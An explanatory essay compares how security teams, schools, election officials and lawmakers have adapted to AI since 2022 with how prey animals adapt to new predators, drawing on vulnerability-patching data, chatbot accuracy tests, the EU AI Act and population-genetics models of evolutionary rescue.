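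Websites and email had the same amount of time to adapt, but only websites had someone who could refuse to deal with those that were slow to change. A similar deadline with no one to enforce it would probably do less good. RSA was also an unusually easy case, because mathematicians could estimate decades ahead how much computing it would take to break each key length. Hardly any other danger from AI has a comparable forecast.

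### What defenders did with Anthropic's head start

Anthropic gave defenders a much shorter head start with Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that it was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks. In April 2026 Anthropic offered the model through Project Glasswing to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, but did not release it to the public. It invited about 150 more organisations in June, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

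The first partners moved quickly, and by 22 May they had used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws that they or Anthropic rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which handles a large share of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an earlier model. By July, partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws, according to a count that The Hacker News attributes to Anthropic.

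Open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain, fared worse. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects itself. Outside security firms, with some help from Anthropic, checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated severe. They confirmed that 91% were real, but only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 severe flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. A severe flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they could not keep up.

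Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found it suspicious that maintainers had patched so few of the flaws, and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that by November Anthropic's public record listed 37,966 findings and 217 fixes. Since early September, findings had grown by nearly 12,000 and fixes by 15. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not security flaws.

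*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) presents the 217 fixes as the result of the whole project, which is too harsh. The record covers Anthropic's scans of open-source software and leaves out what partners fixed in their own products. Mozilla alone had fixed more than 217 flaws by May. The record probably misses some open-source fixes too, since VulnCheck itself traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic. The number of findings is also a poor measure of the work left to do, because Anthropic's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) counts every crash or suspected flaw that Claude produced as a "candidate" before anyone has checked it.

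Even so, defenders clearly found flaws faster than they could fix them. Anthropic said in May that the limit on security was now people's capacity to check, report and patch flaws, rather than to find them. Companies that fix their own code have staff for the work and a direct interest in getting it done. A volunteer who maintains a project in the evenings may have no time to fix flaws and no way to hire help.

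Anthropic has since tried to extend the head start to more defenders. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for open-source security and said that a successor model would scan code for business customers. Those customers receive the model's findings but cannot use the model directly, as The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) notes. In October, Anthropic set up three levels of access for vetted security teams. In a test of one of its models, safeguards blocked 46 of 50 hacking tasks at the lowest level and none at the next, where Anthropic must therefore rely on vetting to keep attackers out.

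### Do defenders or attackers gain more?

There is a good case that defenders will gain more from AI in the long run. They can examine their own code before releasing it, while attackers usually have to wait until it is in use. One patch can protect everybody who installs it. A program also contains a limited number of serious flaws, so a defender who finds and fixes them faster than programmers add new ones will eventually leave attackers few to exploit. Mozilla has argued that AI could in this way end the era of zero-days, flaws that attackers use before the maker knows about them, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*.

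The record so far gives this some support. Attackers had used two of the 442 flaws that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic. Garrity is scathing about Anthropic's publicity but concludes that, for now, giving defenders advanced models helps them more than it helps attackers.

A patch protects no one until somebody installs it, and publishing it tells attackers that the old version has a flaw. Organisations that patch slowly can therefore end up worse off when others find more flaws. Verizon's 2025 study found that organisations had fully patched barely half of the exploited flaws in the equipment that connects their networks to the internet, according to SecurityWeek's *Verizon DBIR Flags Major Patch Delays on VPNs, Edge Appliances*. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* reports that some programmes that reward people for finding flaws, including curl's, have had to close because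 they received too many reports.

Both arguments can be right, but about different organisations. A browser maker that updates its users' computers automatically can use better bug-finding to improve their security within weeks. A hospital with old equipment and a small technical staff has more patches to install but no more people to install them. The average result across organisations is therefore little evidence of whether the hospital is safer.

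Slow organisations don't have to patch everything, though. For every 100 flaws published in the first half of 2026, VulnCheck added only about 1.4 to its list of exploited flaws. In June the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (2026), ordered federal agencies to fix the riskiest flaws quickly and put off the rest. The deadlines run from 3 to 60 days and depend partly on whether the machine is reachable from the internet and whether attackers already use the flaw, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. This is a sensible way to handle a large number of reports, but it works less well against flaws that attackers use before anyone publishes them, which made up 23% of the exploited flaws in the first half of 2026.

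### The four questions applied to computer security

Most organisations recover from a break-in and can learn from it, as prey can when they survive early encounters with hunters. Published lists of exploited flaws also let thousands of other organisations learn from a single victim, which is social learning on a larger scale than any elephant family or sperm whale unit could manage. This learning would fail if an early AI-assisted attack caused damage that a society could not easily repair, such as a long power grid failure, or if victims hid what had happened to them.

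Organisations often fail to notice intruders in their systems. In the cases that Mandiant investigated in 2025, 52% of victims noticed the intrusion themselves, up from 43% the year before, and the rest learned of it from outsiders. The median intrusion went unnoticed for 14 days, or 122 days in cases of espionage or of North Koreans who had got jobs as IT workers. Some intruders remained for nearly 400 days. Many organisations delete their activity records after 90 days, so they could not find out how such an intruder had got in, which they would need to know to fix the weakness or warn others about it.

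Defences improved more slowly than the threat grew in 2025, even before AI-assisted bug-hunting took off. The evidence for 2026 is mixed. Defenders have found far more flaws than attackers are known to have used, but they will lose much of this advantage if they don't install the patches before attackers get similar models. Anthropic estimates that attackers could get them between December 2026 and June 2027.

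The type of threat has also changed more than once. As automatic filters got better at stopping fraudulent email, its share of the break-ins that Mandiant investigated fell to 6%, while the share for fraudulent phone calls rose to 11%. An employee who has learned to distrust a strange email may still believe a helpful caller. A company that adopts AI, even to defend itself, also gives attackers a new target. Companies have installed AI tools that can open sensitive files, and Garrity counted 28 flaws in such products that attackers began to exploit in the first half of 2026.

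## Schools, elections and lawmaking since 2022

Schools, elections and legislatures have all had to respond to AI since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Nobody records their response times the way security companies can count the days between a flaw's publication and its repair, but the dates of their responses show roughly how fast they moved.

| | First exposure | First response | Revised response |
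|---|---|---|---|
| US schools | November 2022: ChatGPT | December 2022 and January 2023: Los Angeles and New York City block it | 2023: both relax their bans. September 2026: both impose new limits |
| US elections | January 2024: phone calls faking President Biden's voice | February 2024: a regulator rules such calls illegal | By March 2026: 28 states have laws on AI in political ads |
| EU lawmakers | November 2022: ChatGPT, 19 months after the first draft of the AI Act | June 2023: Parliament votes to cover the models behind chatbots | November 2025: the Commission proposes later deadlines |
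| US Congress | November 2022: ChatGPT | May 2025: a law against faked intimate images | None yet |

Some harms were much easier to learn from than others. A teacher who gets a chatbot-written essay can often tell what happened, will see it again next week, and loses little each time. If students slowly get less practice at algebra, it may not show until an exam, and then the cause is unclear. A faked video might decide a close election only once, which would leave no repeated cases to learn from.

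### Two rounds of school bans

Los Angeles banned ChatGPT in December 2022, and New York City blocked it on school devices and networks in January 2023. Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland soon followed (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). The bans came within weeks and suited the AI of the time, which for most students was a single website. But students could still use ChatGPT for homework on their phones and home computers. By May 2023 New York's schools chancellor was ready to "embrace" ChatGPT, and by August Los Angeles was looking into a more permissive policy.

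In March 2026, New York proposed guidelines that sorted uses of AI into red, yellow and green. Nearly all student use was yellow, which left the decision to individual teachers. After an intense backlash, the new chancellor admitted that the draft had "missed the mark" and put it on hold.

On 2 September 2026 New York banned AI tools for students up to eighth grade (about age 14) and limited high school students to a few approved tools. The decision affects nearly 600,000 students, or two-thirds of its students, according to *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?* (Klein, 2026). Later that day Los Angeles announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI for all of its roughly 378,000 students, which surprised even some of its officials.

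The new rules have the same gap as the old ones. Ross (2026) points out in *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean* that students can still use chatbots on their own devices. Blocking AI at school has also become harder because ordinary software now includes it. According to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), TechCrunch reported that schools using Google's education software must accept its AI tools to keep access to Search. In this respect, the 2026 restrictions are better suited to the chatbots of 2022 than to current ones.

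But parents and teachers who campaigned for the new limits were worried about more than cheating. Some feared that teenagers would rely on chatbots for emotional support. A school can reasonably keep AI out of lessons for young children even if it can't control what they do at home. Both districts now have a year to work out a longer-term policy.

### Catching cheats, or making cheating harder

Many schools and universities first tried software meant to detect AI-written text. OpenAI released a detector in January 2023 and withdrew it in July because it was too inaccurate. In the company's tests, it caught 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones.

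Suppose chatbots wrote 200 of 1,000 essays. A detector with those error rates would flag 52 of the 200 and 72 of the 800 honest essays, so most of the students it accused would be innocent. Non-native English writers faced a much higher risk of being wrongly flagged. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) tested seven detectors on essays from an English exam for foreign students. On average, the detectors attributed 61% of these human-written essays to AI.

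AI-text detectors have since improved. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that the best commercial detector made almost no mistakes on longer passages. But even a perfect detector would miss a student who takes an argument from a chatbot and puts it into their own words.

Other teachers instead gave more oral exams and assigned more handwritten work in class. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that sales of blue books, the booklets American students use for written exams, had risen by more than 30% in a year at Texas A&M University and by 80% in two years at the University of California, Berkeley. This shift is probably the best example of successful adjustment in education. Supervised exams work equally well against weak and strong chatbots, so teachers don't have to update them with each new model. But a one-hour exam can't replace an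 essay that takes three weeks to research.

### What researchers know about AI and learning

Supervised exams can show that students have learned less, but not why. In a 2025 survey by the research organisation RAND, 54% of American middle and high school students said they used AI for school, according to *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*. Schools were adopting these tools faster than researchers could evaluate them.

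*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), published in November by Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University, shows how far behind the research is. Only 52 of the 1,686 papers in their collection provided strong evidence about cause and effect. Among the 868 newest papers, 201 were randomised trials or used similar methods, but only 32 met the reviewers' standard for such evidence.

According to the review, students generally learned more when AI explained material or guided their practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently. AI also helped teachers give more and better feedback without spending extra time. But in one study, giving teachers an AI support tool reduced their students' motivation and confidence.

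Rismanchian and colleagues (2026) show how hard it can be to notice a diffuse harm. They analysed data from an online mathematics platform used in American schools and colleges. Students could easily paste the platform's text problems into a chatbot, but problems that relied on graphs were harder to enter. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time practising the text problems and did worse on them in supervised tests, relative to the graph problems. They had probably skipped some of the thinking and learned less as a result. Teachers could not have seen this by looking at the homework, which may even have improved.

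The research is growing quickly. An earlier edition of the review, by Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), found only 20 strong papers, none of them about students in American schools. Eight months later there were five strong studies of these students, still very few for a country deciding what to do about AI in every classroom. Most of the newer student studies took place in universities, and no study yet shows whether any gains last. The newest papers date from June 2026, so all of them tested models that students may no longer use.

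Schools also can't rely on meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) describes an audit of 39 meta-analyses of AI in education. All 39 reported benefits, but the audit found that the research had serious flaws that peer reviewers had missed.

### The deepfakes that people expected in 2024

Many people expected AI to disrupt the elections of 2024. According to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026), experts warned that AI could flood voters with deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images of real people). *Don't Panic Yet* reports that 84% of people surveyed in eight countries were concerned about AI-made fakes. Among AI researchers, 86% were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and false information.

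In the best-known incident, thousands of voters received phone calls in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote. The calls came on 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary. On 8 February, the US communications regulator ruled that AI-generated voices in automated calls were illegal without the recipient's consent. It could act in 18 days because it only had to decide that a 1991 law restricting calls with an "artificial or prerecorded voice" also covered AI-generated voices.

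The feared flood of election deepfakes did not arrive. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examined cases from around the world and found that half involved no intent to deceive. Some candidates, for example, had used AI to translate their own speeches. In most of the deceptive cases, someone could have produced similar content cheaply without AI.

Elections may have come through 2024 unharmed because the pressure was light, rather than because election officials had built good defences. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, estimated that American campaigns spent only about $50,000 on AI-made ads in the 2024 elections (Shuham, 2026, *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*). Light pressure may also explain why Madagascar's large animals survived their first hunters.

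### AI ads in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, and Republican-affiliated groups produced 90% of the ads (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). Actual spending was probably higher, since it's often impossible to tell whether an ad used AI.

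By March 2026, 28 states had passed laws on AI in political ads, mostly to require disclosure rather than ban AI use, according to The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns*. There was still no federal requirement. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) identified 164 AI-made ads by early September, 69% of which did not disclose the use of AI.

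Texas passed a law against deceptive political videos unusually early, in 2019, but it applies only during the 30 days before an election. PolitiFact found that a group called Citizens for Sanity posted six AI-made ads mocking James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, almost six months before the vote. Lawmakers had prepared for a last-minute fake that nobody would have time to correct, and the law did not cover ads that ran for months.

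Talarico answered the attacks in his own ads. In one, he walked among television sets showing the AI-made videos and denied their claims one by one. Another was labeled "Made by humans, not AI". He won, although he was one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reports for NPR that the AI-generated ads did not sway voters.

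This result is encouraging, but one election is weak evidence of the ads' effect. Republicans lost races up and down the ballot, so Talarico might have won by more without the ads, or by less if he couldn't have campaigned against them. Republican strategists also told Javaid that campaigns are still learning how to use AI and have much left to try. By 2028, campaigns may be better at using AI and voters may be better at resisting it.

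### Chatbots that answer questions about voting

While states were writing laws about fake videos, many voters started asking chatbots for advice. About half of American adults now use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, according to a Pew survey cited in States United's *AI and Elections* (2026). Labels on ads don't help a voter who gets the wrong registration deadline from ChatGPT, so the state laws mostly address what people worried about most two years earlier.

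Several groups have tested how accurate the answers are:

| Tested by | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Democracy Projects | Early 2024 | 51% of answers inaccurate |
| States United | September to October 2025 | Errors in 6.9% of Google AI's answers and 8.2% of ChatGPT's |
| States United | January to February 2026 | No factual errors |
| Forum AI | Published May 2026 | Nearly 36% of answers about elections contained an error |
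| Innovating for the Public Good | October 2026 | 13.9% of answers wrong or outdated |

These figures don't form a trend, because the groups used different questions, chatbots and standards. The 2024 test in AI Democracy Projects' *Seeking Reliable Election Information* (2024) queried the models through developer interfaces, and Meta objected that its public product would have behaved differently, according to VOA. Forum AI's figure covers four chatbots and comes from the election questions in a wider test on the news, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Only States United tested twice, and its second test covered three states instead of six.

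McQue (2026) reported the October test for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had commissioned a study that put real voters' questions to seven chatbots. Some errors were harmless, but 5.9% of answers could have led someone to miss a deadline or go to vote on the wrong day, for example, according to Bot Mutiny. Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude was wrong or out of date a third of the time, Microsoft's Copilot a quarter of the time and ChatGPT a tenth of the time.

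Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active, because the researchers did part of the test through its developer interface. The nonprofit said its own comparison with the ordinary website had given similar results. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. Companies can learn from errors like a wrong date, since anyone can check the date against the state's website and report the mistake.

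Companies can also overreact, like an animal that hides so long that it eats too little. In February 2026, partway through the States United study, Google AI began answering many election questions with only a list of links, which removed the risk of a false statement but also most of the help. Its earlier summaries had mentioned the official state election site 55.6% of the time, but the lists never explained which link was official.

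Many answers also left out important information. ChatGPT's lists of candidates for governor were incomplete 88.9% of the time, largely because the field kept changing. When people asked for their nearest polling place, ChatGPT mentioned the official site in 88.2% of its answers, because no chatbot had access to the address. States United would like chatbots to refer people to official sites for other questions too.

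There are other signs of progress. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots debunked false stories from foreign propaganda about three-quarters of the time. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that a year earlier he would have recommended an internet search instead, but the tools were becoming more accurate. In Britain, the AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* found that asking a chatbot improved people's political knowledge about as much as searching the web.

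In 2026 tests by the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, chatbots consistently rejected conspiracy theories about elections, but most couldn't recognise AI-made images, audio or video, even when the chatbots had made them (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). A voter who asks a chatbot whether a video is real could therefore become more confident that a fake is real.

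Small shifts in opinion are much harder to detect. In *AI Is Incredibly Good at Changing Voters' Minds, New Research Finds*, Wilkins reports that, in experiments with more than 2,000 Americans, talking to a chatbot that favoured one presidential candidate changed the vote choice of roughly one person in 25. Study participants may listen more patiently than voters at home, so the effect on a real election could be much smaller. But even a fraction of it could decide a close race, and voters would have no obvious error, such as a wrong voting date, to report. Campaigns are already writing online material in the hope that chatbots will repeat it.

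### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before most people had used a chatbot that could write an essay. The draft sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and set strict duties for "high-risk" ones, such as marking exams or choosing whom to hire. A general-purpose model like the one behind ChatGPT doesn't fit this scheme, because people can use the same model to mark exams, write poems or plan a fraud.

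EU governments had begun discussing general-purpose AI before ChatGPT's release, but ChatGPT's success made the issue urgent. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for specific duties on the makers of general-purpose models, and negotiators agreed on a version of them that December. Makers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

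The EU could add these rules quickly because the law was still a draft. If it had passed in 2022, lawmakers would have needed to amend it, which might have taken years. The timing was lucky, and probably few institutions will have a suitable bill in draft when the next surprise comes.

The Act came into force in August 2024, but its duties start in stages. The table compares these stages with a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR gives models software tasks and times how long skilled people take to do the same work. A model's score is the length of task, in human time, that it has a 50% chance of completing.

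| Date | Stage of the AI Act | Best model's task length, by METR's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the law | About 9 seconds (GPT-3) |
| June 2023 | Parliament votes to cover general-purpose models | About 5 minutes (GPT-4) |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin | 2 to 4 hours, depending on the version of the test (GPT-5) |
| August 2026 | Commission can fine the makers of these models | About half a day, with a wide margin of error (Claude Opus 4.6, tested in February 2026) |
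| December 2027 | Duties for most high-risk uses begin | – |

The task length grew at least 800-fold in the little over four years between the first proposal and the start of duties for general-purpose models. It grew at least 24-fold from Parliament's vote to the start of those duties. By the time Europe's rules for chatbots took effect, the systems they covered were far more capable than those lawmakers had in mind two years earlier.

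Models can do tasks 24 times as long as before, but that doesn't make existing laws 24 times worse. The AI Act's ban on social scoring applies equally to weak and strong AI, as the 1991 law on phone calls did. Rules tied to a technical detail go out of date faster. The Act presumes that a model is in the most powerful group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a figure that suited GPT-4 and its rivals. Since late 2024, however, developers have also made models more capable by letting them calculate for longer while they answer, and the threshold doesn't count those calculations. Lawmakers expected the threshold to become outdated, and the Commission can change it without a new law.

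The duties for high-risk uses were due to begin in August 2026. These uses include software that marks students' work, monitors exams for cheating or is meant to influence how people vote. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties, partly because the technical standards for companies weren't ready. Under the revised timetable, most begin in December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, begin in August 2028. European schools and voters will therefore get these protections more than five years after ChatGPT's release and more than six and a half years after the law was first proposed.

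The delay could still be sensible, because companies can't easily follow a rule when nobody has specified what compliance involves, and a badly prepared rule might do little good. But AI development isn't delayed along with the rule, so institutions don't really gain time to adapt.

### US federal law

The United States has done less. President Biden issued an executive order in October 2023 that required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A president can issue or cancel an executive order quickly, so what officials learn under one president may be lost under the next.

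Congress has passed one significant law on a specific harm from AI. The Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made fakes. Websites must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Teenagers whose classmates had made fake nudes of them campaigned for the law, and the House passed it by 409 votes to 2. The harm was frequent, and its victims could describe it to Congress in person, which students could not do for a small loss of practice at algebra.

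Congress has not passed a general law on AI, and its members have disagreed about whether states should regulate it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposal that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for years.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. According to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), in the newsletter Transformer, strong AI legislation is now much more likely, although it would still need President Trump's signature.

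The Take It Down Act gives some idea of how long that might take. Senators introduced it in June 2024, and websites had to comply by May 2026, 23 months later, even though hardly anyone in Congress opposed it. METR found that the length of tasks AI can complete doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. If that rate continued, the length would grow about tenfold in the 23 months that a bill moving at the same speed would need to take full effect.

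## What separated the prey that kept up from the prey that did not

The table sorts the main animal cases by the four questions about survivors, recognition, relative speed and changes in the threat.

| Prey and threat | Did early encounters leave survivors who could learn? | Could prey recognise the danger? | Defences compared with the threat | Did the threat change in kind? | Outcome | Evidence |
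|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African mammals, hominins | Probably many | Yes, today | Kept up, or hunters were few | Yes, firearms | Most species survived | Strong on survival, weak on the reason |
| Large American mammals, skilled hunters | Probably some | Unknown | Too slow | Possibly, new spear points | Most died out | Fossils, dates and simulations |
| Moa, Polynesian settlers | Unknown | Unknown | Too slow | Not known | Extinct in about 150 years | Good on dates, none on behaviour |
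| Madagascar's large animals, people | Probably many | Unknown | Enough while people were few | Yes, farming and herding | Extinct | Fairly good, but dates disputed |
| Guam's forest birds, tree snakes | Few | Probably not | Too slow | No | Most species lost | Direct observation |
| Island quolls returned to dingoes | Few | No | Training did not help | No | Dingoes killed many | Experiments |
| Wyoming moose, wolves | Yes, mothers | Yes, by howls | Improved after one loss | No | Wary again within years | Field experiments |
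| Scandinavian moose, wolves | Yes | Probably | No improvement in 21 years | No | No harder for wolves to kill | Tracks of hunts |
| Sperm whales, whalers | Yes, most | Yes, by boats | Improved quickly, but too little | Yes, steam and guns | Fell by more than half | Logbooks and population estimates |
| Bettongs, cats | Yes, while cats were few | Apparently | Kept up with few cats, not with many | Yes, a fox (earlier group) | Grew, then collapsed | Experiment at one reserve |
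| Crocodiles and monitors, cane toads | Yes, if the first dose was small | Yes, by taste | Improved quickly after small doses | No | Survived better at treated sites | Field experiments at a few sites |

The length of exposure to human hunters doesn't explain which prey kept up. Madagascar's animals failed to adapt even though they probably had thousands of years with people, while a moose mother could become wary after losing one calf.

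How quickly prey developed defences relative to the threat separates the cases much better, but partly because the reasoning is circular. Nobody measured how quickly moa or mammoths became warier, so we infer that they were too slow because they died out. A better test would predict which populations will fail from things we can measure beforehand, such as how fast a species breeds.

In every case where the threat clearly changed in kind, the prey did badly. White rhinos and sperm whales got relief only when people restricted the killing. This pattern may be exaggerated, though, because a new weapon that prey soon learned to evade would have left little historical trace.

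### Following a moving target

Population genetics offers a less circular test. Flight initiation distance is how far away a threat is when an animal flees, and the best distance balances safety against the food the animal loses by fleeing needlessly. If hunters' weapons reach a little further every generation, the best distance keeps growing. Natural selection makes the population's average distance grow too, but the average lags behind the best distance.

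In 1993 Michael Lynch and Russell Lande worked out how fast such a target can move before the population dies out. Bridle, Polechová and Vines explain the result in *Patterns of biodiversity and limits to adaptation in time and space*. With simpler symbols, it is:

critical rate = G × √(2r / S)

- The critical rate is the largest shift in the best value, per generation, that the population can follow indefinitely.
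- G is the genetic variance, which measures how much animals differ in the trait for reasons they pass on to their young.
- r is the population's maximum growth rate per generation, when its average animal has the best value. It already allows for the cost of individuals differing from that average.
- S is the width of selection, which measures how forgiving the environment is. If S is large, an animal far from the best value still does fairly well.

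The formula follows from how the gap between the population's average and the best value changes. Each generation, natural selection closes a fraction G/S of the gap, while the best value moves by k. When the gap is small, the population evolves more slowly than the best value moves, so the gap widens until both move at the same rate. Lynch, Gabriel and Wood (1991), in *Adaptive and demographic responses of plankton populations to environmental change*, showed that the gap then stays constant. Its size is kS/G.

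The gap also lowers the growth rate, by the squared gap divided by 2S. At the critical rate, this reduction equals r, and the population can only just replace itself.

If G is 0.5, r is 0.1 and S is 20, then 2r/S is 0.01, its square root is 0.1, and the critical rate is 0.05 units per generation. If one unit is 10 metres of flight distance, the population can keep up as long as the best flight distance grows by no more than half a metre per generation.

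| Growth in the best distance, per generation | Gap once it settles | Population growth, per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m | 12 m | About +6% |
| 0.5 m | 20 m | 0 |
| 0.6 m | 24 m | About −4% |

At 0.6 metres per generation, the population will eventually die out. But if the animals start at the best distance, the population can still grow for about 70 generations, until the gap reaches 20 metres.

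*Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* (Kopp and Matuszewski, 2013) explains that once the population starts to shrink, it also loses genetic variance. That lowers the critical rate further, so extinction usually follows quickly. In the basic model, the gap doesn't grow without limit before this happens, but *Impacts of limits to adaptation on population and community persistence* (Chevin and Bridle, 2025) describes newer models with a tipping point beyond which it does. This can happen if selection doesn't get stronger as the population falls further behind.

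Weaker selection can lower the critical rate. If S were 80 instead of 20, the population could follow only a quarter of a metre per generation. When animals far from the best value survive and breed almost as well as the others, the population falls far behind before it starts to move quickly. Kopp and Matuszewski add that very harsh selection is also dangerous, because it kills many animals that differ only slightly from the best value. Populations under weak selection also tend to have more genetic variance, which may make up for the weaker selection.

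### Why large animals have less time

The critical rate is measured per generation, but hunters improve over calendar time. If their reach grew by 4 metres per century, an animal with one-year generations would face an increase of 4 centimetres per generation, far below the limit of 50 centimetres. An elephant with 25-year generations would face an increase of 1 metre per generation, twice the limit.

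Slow breeding lowers the critical rate. If r were 0.025 instead of 0.1, the critical rate would fall by half, to 25 centimetres per generation. Chevin, Lande and Mace (2010), in *Adaptation, Plasticity, and Extinction in a Changing Environment*, note that growth per generation is roughly the same across several groups of species. Generation length therefore usually matters more, and species with long generations should generally be at greater risk.

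### How fast real populations can evolve

Pagel, Gardner and Meade (2025), in *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change*, estimated the fastest change that typical wild species can sustain. They simulated nearly 120,000 populations of 1,000 individuals, and based genetic variation and other characteristics largely on studies of real populations. The target trait value then moved steadily, at a different speed for each population.

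Only about 5% of the populations survived all 240,000 generations. Half of the survivors had followed a target that moved by more than 3% of a standard deviation per generation. But mutation gave the survivors about twice as much new variation as the rest, and adjusting for this lowered the median rate to 1.9%. Pagel and colleagues conclude that most species can sustain change of no more than 2–4% of a standard deviation per generation, and that species with generations longer than three or four years are especially vulnerable to climate change.

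They also warn that a population can change steadily and seem to keep up while falling further behind. Researchers can't tell whether it is keeping up unless they know where the target is, which they rarely do.

Populations can evolve much faster when someone keeps them from dying out. In one set of laboratory experiments, fruit flies changed by about 20% of a standard deviation per generation for 75 to 90 generations. In experiments like these, researchers typically discard 80–95% of the animals each generation and breed the rest back to full numbers. A wild population with such losses would probably die out.

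At the estimated rate of 2–4% of a standard deviation per generation, moa could have evolved by about one standard deviation in 30 generations. South American megafauna lived beside people for about 2,500 years before declining. If they bred as slowly as elephants, they had 100 generations, enough to change by two to four standard deviations. African elephants had more than 60,000 generations between the appearance of *Homo erectus* and the hunters of 100,000 years ago.

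So African elephants had plenty of time to evolve a fear of humans, as Jared Diamond supposed. That makes his explanation possible but doesn't show that it is true. Nobody knows how much the American animals needed to change, so they may have run out of time or died out for another reason.

### When the change comes all at once

If skilled hunters arrive suddenly, the best flight distance jumps and then stays the same. Richard Gomulkiewicz and Robert Holt modelled this situation in 1995. If the jump is large enough, deaths exceed births and the population shrinks while it evolves towards the new best distance. If it gets close enough before too few animals are left, the population recovers. Biologists call this evolutionary rescue.

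Whether a prey population keeps up depends on how fast it first declines, how many animals it starts with and how much genetic variance it has, according to *Demographic and Genetic Constraints on Evolution* (Gomulkiewicz and Houle, 2009). A very small population may die out even if it is nearly adapted, because of inbreeding or a run of bad luck.

The next table applies this model to the same invented population, which closes 2.5% of the gap each generation.

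| Sudden jump in the best distance | Generations of decline | Lowest number, starting from 10,000 | Lowest number, starting from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | None | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 30 m | About 16 | 3,900 | 390 |
| 40 m | About 28 | 350 | 35 |
| 50 m | About 37 | 9 | Fewer than 1 |

A sudden 50-metre increase in the best distance would almost certainly wipe out the population, but the population would never shrink if the same increase were spread over 170 generations. In these models, gradual change is much safer as long as it stays below the critical rate.

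One advantage of a sudden jump is that the target then stops moving, so a population that survives the first losses can catch up. Kopp and Matuszewski point out that a population that has fallen behind a steadily moving target doesn't get that chance.

Most of a population can die even when rescue succeeds. During one drought, the average beak size of a population of Darwin's finches increased by 0.66 standard deviations, but 85% of the birds died. According to *How density dependence, genetic erosion and the extinction vortex impact evolutionary rescue*, controlled experiments have confirmed that rescue is most likely in large, genetically varied populations whose traits are already close to what the new conditions favor, but laboratory experiments often leave out features of wild populations.

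### What learning changes

Both models describe traits that animals inherit. Elephants, moose and sperm whales changed much faster than these models allow, probably because they learned.

Chevin, Lande and Mace extended the moving-target model to include plasticity, the changes an individual makes in response to its surroundings, including changes in behaviour. If plasticity covers four fifths of each shift in the target, the population has to evolve only the remaining fifth and could follow a target moving five times as fast, provided that plasticity does not reduce survival or reproduction.

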